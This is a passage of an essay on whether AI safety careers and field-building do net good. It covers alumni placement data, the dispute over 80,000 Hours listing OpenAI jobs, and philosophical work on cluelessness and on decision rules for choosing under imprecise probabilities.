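Later figures are less favourable. The commenter who gave the 1:100 estimate said that MATS's long-term career data show eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities, compared with 35 to one in the survey. In the example, the total for eight safety researchers and one average capabilities researcher is 8 − 0.25 = +7.75. If the capabilities researcher works on pretraining, the total is 8 − 20 = −12. So we need to know what those jobs involve, as well as the ratio, to judge whether MATS does good.

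One person reviewed the profiles of 647 alumni and current participants from nine fellowships, about a third of them from MATS, and estimated that 4.5 percent (about 30 people) worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. The estimate was quick and relied partly on AI tools and subjective judgment. A reader asked for a breakdown by company and role, which one would need to judge the effect.

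MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. It warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound. One column gives the share of each cohort at a "frontier lab", but MATS doesn't define the term. In one cohort, 94 percent of respondents were at an AI safety organisation and 100 percent at a frontier lab, so the two categories must overlap. Readers can't tell from these figures how many alumni went to Anthropic or OpenAI, or what they do there.

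Advertising can also make data look more complete than they are. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that about 80 percent of alumni work in AI safety or security, but in another announcement of the same programme, MATS limits that figure to alumni who graduated before 2025.

### Placement and impact

Even perfect placement data would show only where people work, not whether their work helps or whether the programme changed anything. 80,000 Hours says that BlueDot Impact, a small organisation that runs courses on AI safety, has reached over 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time jobs in the field. If the courses made each of those 1,000 people 10 percent more likely to join, BlueDot deserves credit for almost 100 careers. But the 10 percent is an assumption, and if the true figure were 1 percent, the courses would account for only about ten.

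In 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Sixty percent named at least one programme that it was funding among the four main influences on their careers, and a quarter named a university group. Field-building therefore very likely has some effect on careers. But the survey left out people who had tried the field and gone elsewhere, including anyone put off by a bad course. It also didn't measure whether the careers do good. One respondent to the MATS survey probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the programme, and was less than 70 percent sure that this was a change for the better.

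MATS seems to understand the problem. In its job advert *Impact Analyst*, it seeks someone to measure "counterfactual, marginal impact — not raw outcome counts".

### Should a careers charity list jobs at OpenAI?

In the summer of 2024, after members of OpenAI's superalignment team had resigned, a writer on the EA Forum asked 80,000 Hours to take OpenAI off its job board. The writer thought OpenAI had been manipulative and reckless, and that charities should stop sending it talent for free. The writer thought a few people might still do good there, but only with a clear plan and strong resistance to social pressure, which a job board can't select for. The writer also opposed listing Anthropic jobs, but found that case less clear. Another critic counted 33 Anthropic jobs on the board.

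The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and had lost confidence that it would prioritise safety, but said a listing wasn't an endorsement of the employer. 80,000 Hours had already limited its OpenAI listings to direct safety work and information security, which it considers useful even at a reckless company.

The two sides disagreed about how far to trust a job title. The original critic gave an OpenAI "safety" job a 55 percent chance of having much to do with catastrophic risk, and only a 25 percent chance of doing more good than harm. Someone more sympathetic thought 55 percent was too low for the alignment jobs, because OpenAI had recently published real safety research and people hired to do such work had rarely had to switch to other work. Another critic replied that the pressure is subtler than being made to switch, because employees have strong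 reasons to defer to their employer on borderline projects. A friend of this critic left OpenAI believing they had done good alignment work, but a few months later was aghast at concerns they had once dismissed.

The same critic also argued that anyone qualified for a safety job at OpenAI has already heard of the company, so listing the job mostly affects people who are undecided, by suggesting that 80,000 Hours approves. This is a strong argument, and a participant who defended listing risky employers in general didn't dispute it for these jobs. But the critic made an exception for security specialists, who might never have thought of applying. There is therefore a better case for listing security jobs than safety jobs, even though safety jobs sound closer to the charity's mission.

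Before the dispute, 80,000 Hours had put a note on its job board's listings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with a link to its career review. It reworded the board's disclaimers during the dispute and revised the text again a month later, adding a link to press coverage of how OpenAI treated its staff. Some critics thought no disclaimer could work because readers would assume that a job listed despite a warning must be especially valuable. Others suggested putting the jobs that need more caution in a separate section. One critic offered to reconsider if a survey found that fewer than 10 percent of visitors took a listing as an endorsement. Such a survey would cost little and would settle part of the argument.

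The board has since moved further towards AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager announced that it would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because AI might transform the world within five years. The manager admitted that the change could be a mistake, and added more prominent links to three other job boards. The announcement doesn't discuss vacancies at frontier companies, where the career review still makes an exception for safety and security jobs.

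### Did worry about AI start the race?

A commenter on Bergal's essay argued that, loosely speaking, field-building led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, in which case it "has probably been strongly net negative to date".

Parts of this claim are well documented. The people who founded Anthropic left OpenAI saying they would put safety first. Prominent people in the safety community encouraged engineers to apply, and wealthy allies invested. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, safety research also helped motivate the company's early language models. Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted a model good enough that people could discuss human values with it and give it feedback. He later argued for scaling up as fast as possible without releasing the result immediately, which led to GPT-3. Field-building has also supplied staff. Bergal's own examples of success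 include a former director of Harvard's student AI safety group whom several people persuaded to join OpenAI.

It is much less clear how long everyone else would have taken. Hao argues that other companies and investors committed enormous sums only after ChatGPT. A critic of Anthropic who relies on this reporting guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. But OpenAI's other leaders also wanted to scale up, for reasons that had little to do with safety. And if companies that started later could have caught up by using cheaper chips, releasing a chatbot three years early would bring powerful AI forward by less than three years.

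The field has been harmful on balance only if three things are true: the race would have started substantially later without it, companies wouldn't have made up most of the delay, and the lost time outweighs everything the field has achieved, including its research, the government institutes it helped to create and the public's awareness of the danger. Suppose the field brought powerful AI forward by two years, and each year of lost preparation raises the risk by one percentage point, as in the earlier example. Then the field has done net harm only if its achievements have lowered the risk by less than two points. If each lost year raises the risk by three points, that threshold is six points.

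Bergal thinks that a world without the movement would be worse off, because it would face the same risks with less awareness of them. Another commenter agreed that anyone who blames field-building for the companies must also credit it for the people who warned about them, but found it "pretty plausible" that the net effect is still negative. Nobody in the discussion estimated the size of either effect.

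The answer also wouldn't settle whether to recruit one more person today. Bergal expects field-builders to cause much less acceleration from now on, because so many other people and so much other money are going into AI. *AI safety undervalues founders* similarly notes that a 2022 memo warned against building a mass movement around AI safety, for fear of lowering the field's quality, but frontier companies went on to grow two- or threefold a year regardless. The commenter who found a negative total plausible thinks programmes do harm if they mostly send people to places that reward building more powerful AI, and good if they put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening.

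### What an adviser owes the person she advises

Suppose a student asks the engineer whether to apply for a safety job at OpenAI. Even if the engineer has a firm view, she should tell the student that well-informed people disagree about whether such jobs do good, and explain why. The student can't rely on noticing a mistake later, because a person whose work is speeding up AI may never get any sign of it. 80,000 Hours suggests that bad advice does limited damage because people tend to notice when it doesn't suit them. That is true of advice about fit, since someone who hates programming will find out within months, but not of advice about whether a job does good.

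She should also discuss alternatives, including ones outside AI. Another of Bergal's commenters had met dozens of people with experience working on public health, homelessness and similar problems who seemed to feel pressure to move into AI regardless of their skills. Someone replied that two doctors they knew had made the move and were doing exceptional work. Both can be true, so the advice should depend on the person. Kairos, which supports university groups, has tried to word its decision emails to encourage applicants whose strengths may lie elsewhere to consider other options, without discouraging those who would take a rejection too hard.

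The adviser may also gain from the student's choice. MATS recruits mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so a fellow may take career advice from a future employer. Coefficient Giving funds MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and many university groups, so a student who asks several of them for a second opinion may hear from people with the same funder. If funders judge a programme by its placements, its staff have reason to treat every job offer as a success. The engineer should say who pays her and whether she benefits if the student accepts. If she runs a programme, she should publish how many of its alumni went into capabilities work and how many she lost track of.

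One participant in the job-board dispute decided what to warn people about by asking what they would tell a friend who wanted to join OpenAI. They would start with the company's threats to take back shares employees had already earned, even though other things it had done might be worse for the world.

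## When no single probability can be defended

So far the engineer has estimated how each choice affects the chance of an AI catastrophe, usually by picking a central value. But her choice will also have many effects that nobody can foresee. Even for effects she can foresee, such as speeding up AI, she may have no good reason to pick one central value over another.

James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) uses unforeseeable effects to argue against consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out the argument, which starts from acts that affect who will exist. Each new person affects others, so the consequences keep multiplying, and those anyone can foresee are "a drop in the ocean". Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) gives the example of a priest,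 Max Tremmel, who reported that his colleague Johann Kühberger had told him of rescuing Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys.

Trivial acts have such effects too. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) imagines helping an old lady across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does is partly a consequence of your help.

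### Unknown effects that cancel out

Greaves explains why the good and bad effects don't cancel out over time. Suppose that helping the old lady is worth 1 point and leads to 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or remove a point. On average, the total of those later effects ends up about 80 points above or below zero, and that distance grows with the number of effects. So there is nearly a 50 percent chance that helping her made the world worse.

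Greaves thinks you should help her anyway, because the unknown effects don't change the *expected* value. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If both are equally probable, they cancel out, and the only difference left between the two acts is the 1 point. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an EA Forum reply to Lenman's paper of the same title, likewise holds that high stakes we can't see don't undermine ordinary expected-value judgments.

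Lenman doesn't accept that the two stories must get the same probability. That claim relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them, and the principle can contradict itself. Suppose somebody takes a book from a shelf you have never seen. The chance that its cover is red is one in two if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one in ten if you divide them into ten colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Researchers rely on something like the principle whenever they begin a medical trial by treating the possible results evenhandedly. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, grants that nobody can defend the principle independently, but argues that giving it up would mean giving up all practical reasoning, whatever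 moral theory one holds. In the old lady's case indifference seems right, since anyone who thought that helping her was more likely to produce the dictator would need a reason.

### Reasons on both sides

Greaves thinks other choices are much harder. In what she calls complex cluelessness, you have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act will tend to be substantially better than those of another, other reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her main example is giving money for malaria nets. Saving children's lives probably affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out.

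A career in AI safety usually raises the harder problem. The engineer can check by taking a story about one option and asking whether it is just as plausible about the other. "If I take the safety job, my commute will delay a stranger who is about to conceive a child" is just as plausible about the retail job. But "if I take the safety job, my tests will make a model easier to sell, which will attract investment and speed up AI" is not, because programming for a retailer doesn't attract investment to AI. The hopeful story, in which her tests catch a deceptive model before its release, involves a different mechanism and different evidence, and she has no reason to think the two stories are equally likely or equally important. The same goes for publishing a training method or recruiting a student who might end up doing capabilities work. A choice between two similar teams in the same company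 could be much simpler, since most of the unknown effects would be the same for both.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. The distinction might be hard to draw because, for instance, drivers who stop for the old lady get home late, and someone who looked hard enough could find reasons to think the delay helps their families and reasons to think it harms them. If the paper is right, little would change for the engineer, whose choice is already one of the hard ones, but her problem wouldn't be peculiar to AI.

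Greaves isn't sure how serious the problem is. She says that choices such as which job to accept, whether to have children and whether to give up caffeine have the same structure, yet most people make them without feeling clueless. She concludes that either people who agonise over charity are making a mistake, or her three conditions don't capture what troubles them.

### Sets of probabilities

The engineer's formula for the safety job was $s - d \times c$, where $c$ is the harm of each day of acceleration. She set $c$ at 4, assuming that the world later makes up 30 percent of any lost time, but she may have no better reason to believe 30 percent than 10 or 50.

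Imprecise credences represent her beliefs by a set $P$ of probability functions. Each function $p$ in the set is one complete way of assigning probabilities that her evidence doesn't rule out as unreasonable, and each gives every option an expected value, $E_p$. Option A is determinately better than option B if

$$E_p(A) > E_p(B) \quad \text{for every } p \text{ in } P$$

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) use a slightly weaker condition, that A does at least as well as B on every function and better on at least one. On either definition, if A does better on some functions and B does better on others, neither is determinately better.

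Suppose the functions in her set give $c$ average values from −1 to 10. With $s$ and $d$ at their central values, the safety job scores between −2 and +3.5, and the retail job scores 0. As with the extra money for charity in the earlier example, a small certain benefit need not decide between the jobs. If the AI company also made a donation worth 1 point, the safety job's range would be −1 to +4.5, which still includes 0. The donation would have to be worth more than 2 points for the safety job to score higher than the retail job under every function in her set.

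If the two jobs were exactly equal, any donation would have settled the choice. Greaves points out that most people would happily pick either of two equally good options, unlike Buridan's ass, which starved in the old story because it couldn't choose. Cluelessness is more uncomfortable because one option may be much better, and the engineer can't tell which from what she knows.

But the safety job with the donation is determinately better than the same job without it, even though their ranges overlap, because it scores 1 point more on every function. She therefore has to compare options function by function, which can settle some comparisons that overlapping ranges leave open. Suppose two safety jobs would both speed up AI by half a day, but one has a direct benefit of 3 and the other 2. The harm from acceleration is the same for both, whatever $c$ is, so if the jobs have no other relevant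 differences, the one with the larger benefit is determinately better, even if she can't tell whether either is better than retail.

### Mogensen's argument from the long run

Mogensen uses sets of probabilities to argue that someone who wants to do as much good as possible need not prefer malaria nets to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which pays for treats for seriously ill children. (One such child spent a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick, at a cost to the city of about $105,000.)

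The argument's first premise is that almost all the difference in expected value between two acts comes from their possible long-run effects. Mogensen cites Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. The second premise is that the evidence about long-run effects is so poor that a rational person's set of probability functions should be spread widely enough for some to favour nets and others wishes. The third is one plausible rule for choosing, called maximality, which permits an option unless another has a higher expected value on every function. It follows that either donation is permissible.

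Kollin and colleagues give a simplified version with numbers. Saving a child from malaria is worth 10 points and granting a wish is worth 1. Future generations lose 100 points if humanity runs out of resources and gain 50 if it doesn't. After a donation to Make-A-Wish, the chance of running out is 30 percent, so the donation has an expected value of 6. After a donation for nets, the chance could be anything from 30 to 80 percent, because the children who survive may add to the population. The expected value of that donation is therefore between −60 and +15. If it also did as much certain good as saving another six children, with no effect on resources, the range would be 0 to 75, and the wish would still have the higher expected value under some probability functions.

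The weakest step is the claim about how wide the range of probabilities should be. Mogensen admits that he can't prove it and that it rests largely on intuition. He also describes the philosopher James Joyce's counterexample to the idea that a wide range of possibilities always calls for a wide range of probabilities. You draw a coin with a black side and a grey side from an urn. For every coin in the urn that favours black, another favours grey by the same amount. Your coin could have any bias, but the probability that it lands grey is exactly one half. So the engineer can't justify a wide range for $c$ just by noting that many values are possible. She needs reasons on both sides that don't match up the way the coins do.

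Mogensen thinks the argument applies to AI safety work too, even though that work aims directly at preventing extinction, while malaria nets affect the risk of extinction only by accident. He says there is no good evidence that such work achieves its aim, so people have to rely on hunches, which have a poor record where anyone can check them. He is still inclined to believe that the usual priorities of effective altruists are correct, but he doesn't know how to defend them without downplaying the uncertainty.

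### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, a co-author of *Bracketing Cluelessness*, bases a broader argument on unawareness. Some possible consequences of an act have never occurred to us, and we understand others only in vague outline. For example, "misaligned AIs take over" sounds like one outcome but covers an enormous number of different futures. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni argues that once we account for this, we can't rank strategies by their total effects. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument in three premises:

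1. Suppose you prefer one action because its total consequences for everyone, everywhere, are better. To justify this, you need grounds to expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value. A rule of thumb isn't enough unless you can say why it tracks those consequences.
2. If you understand the consequences too vaguely, you have no grounds to expect that your idealised self would rank the action higher, lower or equal. An exact number would be arbitrary, and so would a best guess about which action is better.
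3. We do understand the consequences of any two actions that vaguely.

If all three are true, nobody can justify preferring any action to any other by its total consequences.

The third premise is the claim about the world. Suppose the effects the engineer has listed add up to +1, and those she hasn't thought of could reasonably average anything from −20 to +20. Her total then lies between −19 and +21. Others, including MacAskill, would set the unknown effects to zero, since she doesn't know whether they are good or bad overall. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing this is no reason to think they balance exactly. When people discover a new effect, they also learn about the kinds of effects they may still be missing. A commenter, Robi Rahman, called this "great news", because people could use the information to correct their estimates. DiGiovanni answered that the information suggests corrections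 in several directions and that it is unclear how to combine them.

In a July 2026 question-and-answer thread, *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), Ben West asked for the clearest case in which a new consideration had turned a good idea into a bad one. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns to get people to eat less beef. These looked good for animals until advocates noticed that people might eat smaller animals instead, and it takes many chickens to provide as much meat as one cow.

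West thought he had read about that problem in a 2007 essay. He also remembered someone warning him in 2015 that an AI safety organisation was doing harm by drawing attention to AI. He thought people had known about these dangers but misjudged their size. He added that effective altruists used to talk a lot about finding new crucial considerations, but have since mostly produced more precise versions of the old ones. DiGiovanni replied that people often give too little weight to a danger they know of only vaguely, without seeing how it would come about, and that such cases still support his argument. His reply is fair, but it makes his claim harder to test, because one can describe almost any misjudgment as vague awareness.

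Another participant thought we could learn little about the far future from a record of only a few decades. Alchemists looking for eternal life discovered gunpowder, and could hardly have imagined modern warfare. West agreed that a lack of recent surprises doesn't rule out later ones.

A lot depends on how wide the range for the unknown effects should be. If it ran from −0.5 to +0.5, the engineer's +1 would still leave the total positive. Robert Jones, posting on behalf of Claude, asked whether the set should include every probability function that the evidence doesn't exclude, or only those that somebody has a positive reason to take seriously. DiGiovanni said neither was quite right. He tries to choose exact probabilities and, wherever the choice among several seems arbitrary, includes them all. Jones then asked whether worries about bias in what people happen to think of justify only a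 limited range. I think this is the right question, because the engineer can't use DiGiovanni's method to decide whether to stop at 0.5 or 20. The boundaries of such a set may be as arbitrary as an exact probability, and Jesse Clifton, who agrees with DiGiovanni about cluelessness, calls them "hopelessly fuzzy".

### Using a best guess anyway

Greaves describes a sceptic who thinks that rational people always have exact probabilities. On this view, the engineer should settle on some probabilities and choose the option with the highest expected value. Someone else with the same evidence might choose differently, but neither faces a special problem. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, takes a similar view. Credal fragility means having a best guess that more thought or evidence could easily overturn. A person can act on such a guess while looking for more evidence.

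Lewis also argues that, in practice, people like us make better decisions when they aim for exact probabilities. DiGiovanni considers this circular, because finding out which method gives better decisions on average requires weighting each kind of decision, and the weights depend on the exact probabilities in dispute. This reply is good for the far future, where nobody sees the results, but weaker for questions whose answers we eventually learn. For example, an engineer who forecasts whether her company will adopt a new safety test can check later whether using numbers made her more accurate.

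Other critics think the conclusion is so implausible that one of the premises must be false. *Should you go with your best guess?* accepts that imprecise beliefs make a very wide variety of actions permissible, but suggests that the problem may be the very ambitious aim of counting every consequence for everyone. It adds that disliking an argument's conclusion doesn't justify changing one's beliefs about the evidence. DiGiovanni similarly argues that nobody can simply see which action has better total consequences, so a strong feeling about it needs other support.

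Another reply is that people have to choose. Nate Soares argues that even waiting is a kind of bet, and that we have to turn our uncertainty into a decision when it is time to act. If the engineer takes the safety job, she acts as if $c$ is below 6, the break-even point against retail, so she may as well think about $c$ openly. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give her a reason to choose one option over another. If she joined the AI company because of a coin toss, she would be acting as if $c$ were below 6, but she would have learned nothing about $c$. Soares's point matters more over a whole career. If she acts as if $c$ is low one year and high the next, she may keep changing jobs and never become good at any of them.

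Lewis also argues that because people's guesses about hard geopolitical questions beat chance, their guesses about which actions do more good should be at least slightly better than nothing. DiGiovanni grants that this is weak evidence. But nobody has checked guesses about total consequences, and those guesses may reflect which ideas people find interesting. As with the 51/49 job, being right more than half the time isn't enough if the wrong guesses do more harm than the right ones do good.

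In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) replies to Lenman on statistical grounds, arguing that we have good reason to think certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. Statistical evidence is most useful where many people have tried similar things and someone has recorded the results. The engineer could find out how often safety tests catch real faults, or how much a new employee speeds up a project, which would help her estimate $s$ and $d$. Such evidence would help much less with $c$, because nobody has yet lived through the arrival of superintelligence.

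### Would a better theory help?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that people also lack exact models and overlook possibilities in ordinary decisions, yet aren't clueless about them. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree, and that people become clueless when their comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. He thinks this usually doesn't happen with ordinary problems, because we understand how they work or have succeeded at similar ones before.

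Ngo then asked whether we would still be clueless about founding AI safety movements if we had a theory of society and politics as good as 20th-century economics. DiGiovanni thought we would, because founding a movement that makes the far future go better is too unlike the cases such a theory would cover.

In the July thread, West asked what would happen if the theory did cover the right cases, such as movements that try to shape transformative technologies. He also asked whether we are clueless because nobody has developed the theory yet, because nobody could ever test it when we never observe the far future, or because even a tested theory would leave out the considerations that matter most.

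DiGiovanni attributed our cluelessness mostly to a lack of theory, though he was open to the other explanations. With enough information and good enough models, people could in principle stop being clueless without observing the far future. But he suspected that even West's theory wouldn't be enough. Accuracy in forecasting a few years ahead might not extend to the far future, and a theory that captured everything relevant would have to be extraordinarily complex. He guessed that humanity is getting slightly less clueless, partly because rapid progress in AI makes it easier to reason about what will shape the future.

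So DiGiovanni's conclusion could be temporary. His argument still applies to the options this might seem to favor, such as researching cluelessness itself or saving money until people know more, because their total consequences are just as hard to foresee. Anyone who thinks these cautious options are clearly better than a safety job has to reject the third premise at least for them, and should explain why their unknown effects are easier to judge than the job's.

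Critics haven't yet changed the minds of the argument's main defenders. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that a competition for critiques attracted 76 essays. The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, saw promise in the winning entries but withheld an extra prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their views. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because all three had already published work in its favour.

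### What follows if the argument works

If DiGiovanni is right, the engineer can no longer say whether the safety job is better or worse overall than the retail job. The argument also rules out telling her to stay out of AI because safety work has done more harm than good, since that too compares total consequences. In judging the competition, Clifton gave an example of how the same uncertainty can support opposite choices. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company could be the best option under one probability function, but under another it could be terrible, and leaving to campaign for a pause would be better.

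Turning down every AI job isn't safe in this sense. The retail job scored 0 in the earlier examples because it was the baseline for the other jobs, and its long-run consequences are also unknown. If she chose it because it seemed less likely to do harm overall, she would be relying on a judgment that, on this argument, she can't make. She could still have a moral objection to contributing to dangerous work, though even a duty not to cause harm needs limits, or it would forbid almost everything she does.

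DiGiovanni stresses that people who are clueless about total consequences can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion. He also thinks that anyone who rejects the argument should say which premise is wrong, because the answer affects what to do. Someone who counts only the effects we can judge, an approach called bracketing, arguably has reason to prefer work with near-term benefits. Someone who trusts best guesses about everything should take strange and distant considerations seriously even when they are inconvenient.

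The argument also has much less force for someone with narrower aims. If the engineer only wants to improve the chance that people alive today survive the next 30 years, she has far fewer unknown possibilities to consider. But she could still be unable to decide, because her range of −2 to +3.5 for the safety job came entirely from disagreement about acceleration and didn't include any effects on the far future.

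## Comparing decision rules when the sign is unknown

The engineer still has to pick an offer, even if her set of probability functions doesn't rank the three. Philosophers and policy analysts have proposed several rules for this. In the earlier estimates, the company safety job scored +1 (with a range of −9 to +7), the government institute +0.8 (with a range of −0.5 to +2) and the ordinary job 0. Suppose that each end of a range is the job's expected value under some probability function that her evidence doesn't rule out, and that the ranges vary independently, so the company job could be at its worst while the institute is at its best.

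A decision rule should permit some useful work that carries risk, to avoid paralysis, and forbid some dangerous gambles, to avoid recklessness. The first two offers can serve as examples of useful but risky work, and the earlier pretraining job as an example of a dangerous gamble. The pretraining job scores −5*c*, where *c* is the harm from each day of acceleration. Its score is −20 at the central value of *c*, and ranges from −50 when *c* is 10 to +5 when *c* is −1.

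### Four simple rules

| Rule | Company | Institute | Ordinary job | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest central estimate | +1 | +0.8 | 0 | Company |
| Maximality | permitted | permitted | permitted | Any of the three |
| Maximin (best worst case) | −9 | −0.5 | 0 | Ordinary job |
| Equal weight on best and worst | −1 | +0.75 | 0 | Institute |

The first rule is ordinary expected value with a best guess for every number. The philosopher John Broome recommends it for climate policy, as Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) report in *Tough enough?*, although he accepts that the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities. The rule permits the company job and rejects pretraining. But Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a choice can be best on one's best guess and disastrous on other probabilities that the evidence allows. A colleague whose best guess is that 55 percent of lost time comes back would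 put *c* at −1. Pretraining would then score +5, more than the safety job, but it would do 20 units of harm if the true figure were 30 percent.

Maximality, the permissive rule in Mogensen's argument, lets her take any of the three offers, because each beats the other two on some functions. Unfortunately, it also lets her take the pretraining job, because if *c* is −1, pretraining scores +5, while the safety job scores +3.5 (with its other numbers at their central values) and the institute at most +2. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the set of functions to a committee. Under maximality, a single member can veto any recommendation against an option, even if all the others think it is terrible.

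The verdict can also change when the edge of the set moves slightly, as Vinding (2026) argues in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. The safety job beats pretraining whenever *c* is above about −0.67. Maximality forbids pretraining if the engineer thinks at most 53 percent of lost time could come back, but permits it, even though it might do 50 units of harm, if she allows for 54 percent.

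Maximin compares only the worst cases. It rules out pretraining, and also the institute job, because that job could do half a unit of harm. As long as some alternative scores exactly 0, maximin rules out any work that could do harm. But the ordinary job's 0 was only a baseline. If its range were −1 to +1, maximin would favor the institute. The rule therefore protects her only against the harms she has included in her estimates.

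The fourth rule averages the best and worst cases, and a more general version lets her choose the weights. She should take the ordinary job if the best case gets less than 20 percent of the weight, the institute job if it gets 20 to 63 percent, and the company job if it gets more. She would never choose pretraining, because both its best and its worst case are lower than the company job's. The rule therefore passes both tests, but she has to defend the weights, and it ignores every function between the two extremes. Mogensen and Thorstad imagine two tax policies that do equally well if markets work perfectly and equally badly if they fail completely. One does much better in between, but the rule ranks them equally, and would rank the other higher if it did even slightly better at the extremes.

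Vinding proposes measuring *how far* one option is preferable to another. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of their ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. The institute is preferable to the ordinary job to degree 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, and to the company job to degree 1.75/9.25, or about 0.19. When the result is above 1, the ranges don't overlap. A small change at the edge of the set changes these figures only slightly. Clifton called the idea novel in the competition results published by Aldred and Tremlett. Besides the fuzzy boundaries, he objected that the formula violates independence, which requires that mixing the same third prospect into both options not change how they compare. If the institute and company jobs also had the same unknown effect, somewhere between −20 and +20, the degree of preference would fall from 0.19 to 0.04, although the difference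 between the jobs would be the same.

### Good enough on most of the probabilities

Researchers at the RAND Corporation take a different approach to long-term policy, called Robust Decision Making. In one study, Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for efficient technology. They simulated the policies under 1,611 combinations of assumptions and looked for a policy that was never much worse than the best alternative. The tax and subsidies together could beat the tax alone if, for example, people differed in their preferences and the technology became cheaper as more people adopted it.

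The rule behind this work is robust satisficing. You set a threshold for a good enough result and choose the option that meets it on the largest share of the probability functions. If the engineer's functions are spread evenly over each range, her choice depends on the threshold:

| Good enough means | Company | Institute | Ordinary job | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least −5 | 75% | 100% | 100% | Institute or ordinary job |
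| At least 0 | 44% | 80% | 100% | Ordinary job |
| At least +1 | 38% | 40% | 0% | Institute |
| At least +1.5 | 34% | 20% | 0% | Company |

If she wants only to avoid doing harm, she should take the ordinary job. Under the rule, the more good she insists on doing, the more risk she should take. At a threshold of +3, the rule selects the company job, which falls short of that threshold on three quarters of the functions.

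A low threshold that marks off disasters works better. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed threshold suits catastrophic risks, because a catastrophe is still a catastrophe when nobody could have prevented it. They also suggest that meeting the threshold could be only a necessary condition, and that other considerations could decide between the options that pass. With a threshold of −5, the institute and the ordinary job pass on every function, and the engineer can take the institute job for its higher central value. Pretraining passes on only 18 percent. This version permits some risky work and forbids the gamble, but the engineer has to justify the −5. If she lowered it to −9, the company job would also pass on every function, and she would choose it for its higher central value.

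Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to elections to argue for looking for a good enough option instead of the one that is best on the most functions. Choosing whatever is most often best resembles plurality voting, in which similar candidates split the vote. In the engineer's case, the institute is best on 50 percent of the functions, the company on 39 and the ordinary job on 11. If a second institute makes her an almost identical offer, each institute is best on about 25 percent, so the company wins although its job is no better than before. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable. At a threshold of +1, each institute is still good enough on 40 percent of the functions and the company on 38. Mogensen and Thorstad also reject the RAND practice of judging options by how far they fall short of the best one available, because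 a new offer could then change which of the old ones are good enough.

A more basic problem is that the percentages assume the functions are spread evenly, which looks like the kind of exact probability the engineer said she couldn't justify. If each function had an equal chance of being correct, she could average them and go back to ordinary expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad's possible answer is that the whole set of functions describes her opinion. The individual functions aren't rival candidates for the truth, so a share of them isn't a probability. They aren't sure this will persuade people, and note that RAND's researchers often describe probabilities as *unknown*, which suggests one of the functions is the right one.

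### Setting some effects aside

All these rules count every effect, whereas bracketing counts only those we can judge. Kollin and colleagues give the example of comparing malaria nets with the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Under bracketing, we set aside the effects on future generations and choose the nets, which score 10 points to the foundation's 1.

Bracketing comes in two forms. Bottom-up bracketing compares the options for each beneficiary separately, drops everyone for whom it is unclear which is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. Top-down bracketing compares the options by their *total* effect on groups of beneficiaries. It uses the largest groups for which this comparison is determinate, meaning that adding anyone else would make it unclear. One option ranks above another if it is at least as good for every such group and better for at least one.

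The forms can lead to different choices. In an example adapted from Kollin and colleagues, two projects affect Ana, Ben and Cleo, and the results depend on whether a claim is true. Nobody can assign that claim a probability. Where the table has two figures, the first applies if the claim is true and the second if it is false.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 10 or 0 | 0 or 20 |
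| Cleo | 0 or 10 | 20 or 0 |
| Total | 11 | 20 |

Either project could be better for Ben, and the same is true for Cleo. Bottom-up bracketing leaves them both out and chooses A, because Ana gains a point. But B does more good in total whether the fact is true or false. Top-down bracketing chooses B, because the total for all three people is determinate and nobody has to be left out. Kollin and colleagues favour the top-down form for this reason.

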